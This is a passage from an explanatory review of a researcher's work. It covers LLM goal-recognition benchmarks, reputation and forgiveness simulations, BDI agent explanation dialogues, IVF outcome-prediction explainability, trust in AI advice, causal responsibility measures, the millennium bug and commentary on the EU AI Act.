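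They compared the landmark method with two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and two smaller models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Each problem had about 14 candidate goals. The table shows how often the answer included the true goal across four domains, with the average number of goals returned in brackets.

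| Method | 10% of plan seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landmarks | 45% (1.3) | 69% (1.1) | 99% (1.2) |
| GPT-OSS | 67% (4.9) | 77% (2.7) | 97% (1.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% (4.6) | 45% (1.7) | 79% (1.3) |
| GPT-4o | 44% (4.1) | 36% (2.0) | 45% (1.8) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3% (0.1) | 7% (0.1) | 25% (0.3) |

GPT-OSS was more accurate than the landmark method when evidence was sparse, but only by returning almost four times as many goals. With the full plan visible, it was nearly as accurate as the landmark method and returned about as few goals. It took roughly 100 seconds per problem, compared with about three for the landmark method. GPT-4o did hardly any better when it saw ten times as much of the plan. Qwen often returned an empty or unusable answer.

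Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in their ability to combine new evidence, since all the domains used familiar names. The amount of reasoning before the answer may also explain much of the difference. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens, or word fragments, per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The prompt asked for scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to give its scores immediately. Length alone does not explain the difference, since Qwen produced even more text than GPT-OSS. Gusmão and colleagues did not test a prompt that asks for the reasoning first, which they leave to future work.

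The prompt also included no warning that actions might be missing from the sequence, which seems to have caused some of the errors. In one case Qwen detected an action that could not follow from the one before it, labelled the sequence impossible and stopped. GPT-OSS sometimes worked around such gaps, but in one problem it responded by giving every goal the same score.

Other errors are harder to blame on the prompt. GPT-4o gave explanations that contradicted its own scores and tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about incomplete plans but often settled on one goal too early. In one problem it correctly narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, and then chose a wrong one.

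### Reputation and forgiveness

Goal recognition helps an agent predict what another will do next, and reputation helps it decide whether to cooperate. In their 2023 conference paper *Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game*, Griffiths and Oren studied reputation with a simple simulation. In each round, a randomly chosen donor can give up 0.1 of its own payoff to increase another agent's by 1. Everyone does better if everyone donates, but each donor keeps more by refusing.

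Each agent has an image score from −5 to +5, which rises when others see it donate and falls when they see it refuse. An agent donates if the recipient's score meets the donor's threshold. Agents that earn more have more offspring, which usually inherit their thresholds. The simulations had 100 agents and ran for 100,000 generations.

With image scores, an agent that refuses to help a persistent freeloader damages its own reputation. This weakness is well known, and errors make it worse. Griffiths and Oren let some donations fail and some observers mistake a donation for a refusal, or the reverse. Both kinds of error reduced cooperation, and mistaken observations reduced it more.

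They then tested generosity, which gives agents a small fixed chance of overlooking a bad record. In action generosity, a donor sometimes helps an agent it would normally refuse, and in assessment generosity, an observer sometimes gives a good assessment instead of a bad one. In earlier work where reputation was either good or bad, Schmid and colleagues had found that assessment generosity reduced cooperation and that action generosity helped only in small amounts. With the 11-point scale, Griffiths and Oren found that both types increased average payoffs, and that action generosity helped more.

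A finer scale probably helps because one mistaken observation moves an agent's score by a single point instead of turning a good reputation into a bad one. Griffiths and Oren's mathematical analysis gives this some support, since cooperation generally rose with the number of possible scores. However, the calculations were feasible only for very small groups, such as four to six agents. With generosity, a little error produced higher payoffs than none, a result that remains unexplained.

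The University of Aberdeen lists a 2026 journal article by Oren on the same subject, *Generosity and Forgiveness: The Importance of Nuanced Reputation*.

Forgiveness differs from generosity in that it depends on the other agent's reputation, and each agent has its own tendency to forgive, which its offspring can inherit. The 2023 paper sets the chance of forgiving an agent with image score s at

e^((s − 5) / f),

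where a higher f means a more forgiving agent. At the highest value tested, f = 1.67, the chance is about 30% for a score of 3, 5% for a score of 0 and under 1% for a score of −3. (The paper gives roughly 0.5 for a score of 0, but its formula gives 0.05.)

Griffiths and Oren expected forgiveness, the more selective approach, to work well, but it helped less than generosity. Payoffs rose moderately when agents were forgiving in deciding whether to donate. Forgiveness in judging others had almost no effect when observers missed a fifth of interactions, and helped somewhat when they missed fewer.

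They were surprised because they thought forgiveness could evolve into a uniform rule that worked like generosity. The formula makes that difficult, since none of the five values of f they allowed gives every recipient the same chance of help. An agent's score can fall to −3 through other agents' mistakes, even if it has done nothing wrong. A donor that would otherwise refuse to help that agent has a 5% chance of helping under the most generous setting, but less than 1% under the most forgiving one.

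## Explaining AI decisions, and public statements on technology

### Finding where two accounts differ

Besides goal recognition and reputation, which help an agent understand others, Oren has worked on helping people understand agents. Dennis and Oren (2022) point out in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* that a BDI agent's plans are nested and often very detailed, so following them can be as hard as debugging any other program. This is true even though the agent's program already works with beliefs and goals, which ought to make it easy to explain.

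Louise Dennis, of the University of Manchester, and Oren propose a dialogue between two participants, normally the agent and a person. Each has a step-by-step record of what they think the agent perceived, believed, planned and did. One asks why the agent did or didn't do something at a given moment, and each answer goes one step further back, from an action to the plan it came from, from a plan to the beliefs that made it run, and from a belief to the sensor reading or earlier plan that produced it. They stop when they find a difference, such as a reading only one of them knew about, a plan one of them lacks, or a disagreement about which plan has priority.

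In their main example, a planetary rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second site and drill for a sample, but it stops at the waypoint. The person asks why it did not make the second move at step 17, and the rover asks why the person expected it to. The person names a plan that applies if the rover is at the waypoint, has the goal of reaching the site and believes the terrain is safe. The two agree that the rover had been at the waypoint since step 14 and had held the goal since step 11. The person thinks the terrain had been safe since step 6, but the rover's record lists it as unsafe from step 15. When the person asks why, the rover answers that it perceived the change at step 15. The dialogue ends there because the program has no further explanation for a sensor reading.

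Dennis and Oren prove that a participant always has a legal reply and that every dialogue ends, since the answers keep moving back towards the start of the record. They also prove that if the two records disagree about an action, some dialogue will reach an underlying difference. That dialogue may find only one difference, so the participants might have to correct their records and start again.

These proofs assume that both sides apply the agent's rules without mistakes, whereas a person may forget a belief or overlook a plan. The "person" in the rover example was a second program. Dennis and Oren also picked their examples from a large number of generated dialogues because these made sense to read, and they acknowledge that many others contained digressions. In their second example, a robot inspects barrels when the person expected it to inspect a wall. The person thinks the wall has priority,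 while the robot's plans rank the two jobs equally. By the end of the dialogue, the robot can identify this mismatch, but Dennis and Oren left out the separate step of telling the person.

Dennis and Oren left tests with people to future work, so we don't know whether their method helps people understand an agent. Winikoff and Sidorenko surveyed people about a different method in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*. Their participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included what the agent values, and found explanations with a single factor too short. Dennis and Oren's dialogue can show that one plan ranks above another, but not why the programmer ranked them that way.

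### What IVF patients ask

The rover's explanations can only refer to what is in its program. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, including Oren (2025), found that patients often want to know about things a program leaves out.

They studied OPIS, a public online calculator that predicts the chance of a live birth over up to six cycles of IVF. It uses factors such as the woman's age, previous pregnancies and how long she has been trying to conceive. Its developers built the model from the records of 113,873 women who had IVF in the UK between 1999 and 2008.

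The team first analysed 62 feedback forms that 48 patients and 14 healthcare professionals had submitted between May 2020 and October 2024. All the professionals said they could understand the results, compared with 78% of patients. Apart from display problems, patients most often asked why the calculator did not account for something about them. One patient with severe endometriosis assumed that the true chance was lower than the prediction. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live birth. Users of the calculator do not see this explanation. Another patient had gone straight to IVF because she was in a lesbian relationship, so the question about time spent trying to conceive did not fit her situation.

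Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that an explanation should distinguish between four cases:

- The developers considered the factor and found that it made no difference.
- Earlier research had already ruled it out.
- It matters, but the data include too few patients like this one.
- The model has no information about it.

Common methods of explaining a model show how its inputs affected the result, so they don't help someone who asks about a factor that isn't an input.

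The team then recruited people through UK fertility support groups for an online survey. Thirteen took part, and the team excluded two who had no experience of IVF. The other 11 looked at a prediction for an example patient and answered questions about the graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their own understanding at 0.86 on average but scored 0.76 on the questions. Those who felt they understood the prediction better tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.75) but do worse on the questions (−0.4). If that pattern held up, people could come to trust a display they don't understand. With 11 people, though, a correlation of −0.4 could easily be chance. Eight of them had a master's degree or doctorate, so most patients would probably find the graph harder.

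Only one participant mentioned the model's accuracy unprompted, but eight chose questions about its performance or data from a list. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that patients may have such concerns without knowing how to put them in technical terms. The list may also have prompted these concerns.

The team proposes replacing the fixed display with a dialogue. They consider general-purpose language models unsuitable on their own, partly because these models invent facts, and suggest drawing the system's answers from checked sources. They did not test such a system. Of the four participants they interviewed, two liked the idea, while one described frustration with chatbots that gave impersonal answers.

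### How far people follow an AI's advice

An explanation should make people trust a system as much as it deserves, rather than simply trust it more. Allan, Oren and colleagues (*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, 2021) call this range of trust the "Goldilocks zone". They argue that we will decide when to defer to AI using the same mental habits we use with other people. If so, we would expect people to follow an AI more when it seems reliable and when they are less sure of their own knowledge. They report that a research council grant to Oren funded the work.

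They tested this with memory experiments on young adults, with about 100 participants in each of the first two experiments. Participants looked at household scenes for either 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered two-choice questions. Before some questions, they saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI or another person.

In the first experiment, participants followed a helper more if the researchers had described it as right eight times out of ten instead of six, and also after the shorter viewing. Both effects appeared for AI and human helpers. However, the helper's reputation did not matter more when participants' memory was weaker. Participants also rated their own memory as less reliable when they compared it with an AI's than with a person's, although both kinds of helper were equally accurate.

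In the second experiment, each answer carried a label saying it was "very likely", "likely" or "as likely as not" to be correct. Participants followed answers with the first two labels more than those with the third. After the shorter viewing, they relied more on "very likely" answers, but not on the others. The tendency to overrate the AI almost disappeared. In a third experiment, the answers' actual accuracy varied, and participants followed the more accurate ones more.

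These results support the idea that people treat advice from AI much as they treat advice from other people, at least in a simple task with little at stake. They give less reason to expect that trust will stay at the right level. In the first two experiments, helpers were right only half the time, whatever reputation or label the researchers gave them, so participants were following claims about accuracy that were often false. Such labels can keep trust at the right level only if the system's confidence matches how often it is right.

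### Measuring responsibility

When several agents contribute to an outcome, it may be unclear how much each is responsible for it. In *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu, Najib and Oren (2025) offer a measure of causal responsibility, which is the effect of an agent's choices on the outcome, not moral blame. They extend two definitions from earlier work by Parker, Grandi and Lorini to agents that act with some randomness.

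An agent has active responsibility for an outcome if its actions guaranteed that outcome whatever the others did, provided the group could have avoided it. The agent has passive responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted the same.

Their example is a game in which two players each choose whether to catch a ball. If both try, they collide, and if neither does, the ball drops. If only one tries, that player scores. Consider the outcome "the ball drops or player 2 scores". Once player 1 decides not to catch, one of these must happen, so player 1 has active responsibility. Its degree is

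probability of the outcome through player 1's choice / total probability of the outcome.

Here the degree is 1 because the outcome can happen only if player 1 does not catch. It would be 1 whether player 1 skipped 1% or 99% of catches, since it measures the player's share in the outcome, not how likely the outcome was.

Now suppose both try to catch and collide. Either could have prevented this by holding back, so both have passive responsibility. Its degree is the share of the ways to avoid the outcome, weighted by probability, in which only that agent changes its action. If each player tries for half of all balls, the four combinations are equally likely and three of them avoid a collision. In one of those three, player 1 holds back while player 2 still tries, so player 1's degree is one third. (The general formula printed for this example does not follow from the definition, although it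 also gives one third here.)

An agent can then weigh its responsibility against its expected reward. Mu and colleagues show how to compute Nash equilibria for agents that do this. For example, if the players care only about minimising their responsibility for drops and collisions, one solution is for player 1 to catch and player 2 to hold back. Mu and colleagues also prove that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the calculation may still take a very long time. The paper has worked examples but no experiments, and it assumes that agents see the whole situation and ignore its history.

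Two of the three, Mu and Najib, returned to the problem without Oren in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They criticise the earlier approach for lacking counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and for not guaranteeing a fair division. The first criticism seems too strong, since passive responsibility already involves such reasoning. The second is justified, because the earlier definitions don't make the agents' degrees of responsibility add up to a meaningful total.

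Their replacement uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total according to what each participant contributes. Suppose two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Braking would fail to stop car 1 in 20% of cases and car 2 in 60%. If both had braked, the risk would have fallen from 1 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so they share responsibility for the difference of 0.88. Car 1 would have cut the risk by 0.8 by braking alone, or by a further 0.48 if car 2 was already braking. The average, 0.64, is its responsibility. The same calculation gives 0.24 for car 2, which had less power to prevent the crash.

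### The millennium bug

Oren's clearest personal statement on technology policy is a December 2019 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The University of Aberdeen lists its title as *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson*.

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have treated 2000 as 1900. Oren writes that this could have caused wrong interest payments and navigation errors and shut down monitoring software, and that failures might have spread through power, telephone and financial networks. Programmers rewrote software to use four digits or, where memory was too limited, to read low numbers as years in the 2000s. Hardware with the fault had to be replaced. Preparations cost an estimated $300 billion.

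Little went wrong on the day, and some people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, perhaps to make money for programmers. Oren argues that the repairs prevented more failures. He warns that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists use the supposed false alarm as a reason to distrust experts. He also describes a similar fault due in 2038, when the counter that many older Unix systems use for dates will run out of space.

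The main objection is that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little to prepare and also had no serious trouble. Oren replies that they benefited from others' preparations because suppliers released software fixes worldwide. Oren adds that code reviews and preparedness exercises gave ample evidence that the damage would have been much greater without the preparations.

This reply works well for widely used software, since a Korean bank running a repaired American database would benefit from the repair. It does not explain what happened to software written for a single organisation, or to faulty hardware, which by Oren's own account somebody had to replace. If countries that did little had many such systems, some should have failed badly. They mostly did not, which suggests that these faults were rarer or easier to fix afterwards than people had feared. Oren gives no results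 from the reviews or exercises that might settle the matter. He makes a good case that the bug was real and that repairs prevented harm, but he does not show that all of the $300 billion was necessary.

### Statements on AI

Oren played a small part in a 2021 response to the European Commission's draft AI Act. Cserne, Ducato and Živković wrote it as a working group at the University of Aberdeen's Centre for Commercial Law. Their *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"* lists Oren among seven colleagues whose comments they incorporated. They submitted it on behalf of the centre and noted that it did not necessarily represent the views of other schools, including Oren's. It doesn't identify which comments came from Oren, so we can't treat its recommendations as Oren's own.

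The group welcomed the draft's stricter rules for riskier systems, but thought several of its bans were too narrow. They wanted the ban on manipulative systems to cover likely effects as well as intended ones, and pointed out that social scoring by private companies could do as much harm as social scoring by governments. They also wanted the limits on remote biometric identification to apply online and to private companies. They suggested banning large-scale emotion recognition in public places and treating all other uses of it as high-risk.

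They were also concerned about enforcement. The draft let providers of many high-risk systems check their own compliance, and the group doubted that regulators would have the resources to catch failures. The draft also seemed to allow European companies to develop systems banned in the EU and sell them elsewhere.

The group's recommendation closest to Oren's research was to give people affected by an AI system's decisions the right to learn the logic behind the system, see its records and error rates, object to its use and contest the result. The draft gave them little more than the right to know, in certain cases, that they were dealing with AI.

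Oren's statement as interdisciplinary director, on the University of Aberdeen's data and AI page, is undated but probably from 2026, when the role first appeared on Oren's profile. Oren writes that the university should develop these technologies "responsibly and in ways people can trust" and use them for the public good. Oren lists trustworthy and responsible AI as an existing strength, along with AI for health and for farming and food, where the university has a £10.6 million doctoral training centre. The statement promotes the university's research and does not define "responsible" or discuss particular risks or laws.

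Judging by the titles of the latest 50 publications that the University of Aberdeen lists for Oren, only the AI Act commentary is about AI regulation. None appears to be an interview or open letter on AI safety or extinction risk. But academic publication lists often omit interviews and signed open letters, so Oren may have commented on these subjects elsewhere.
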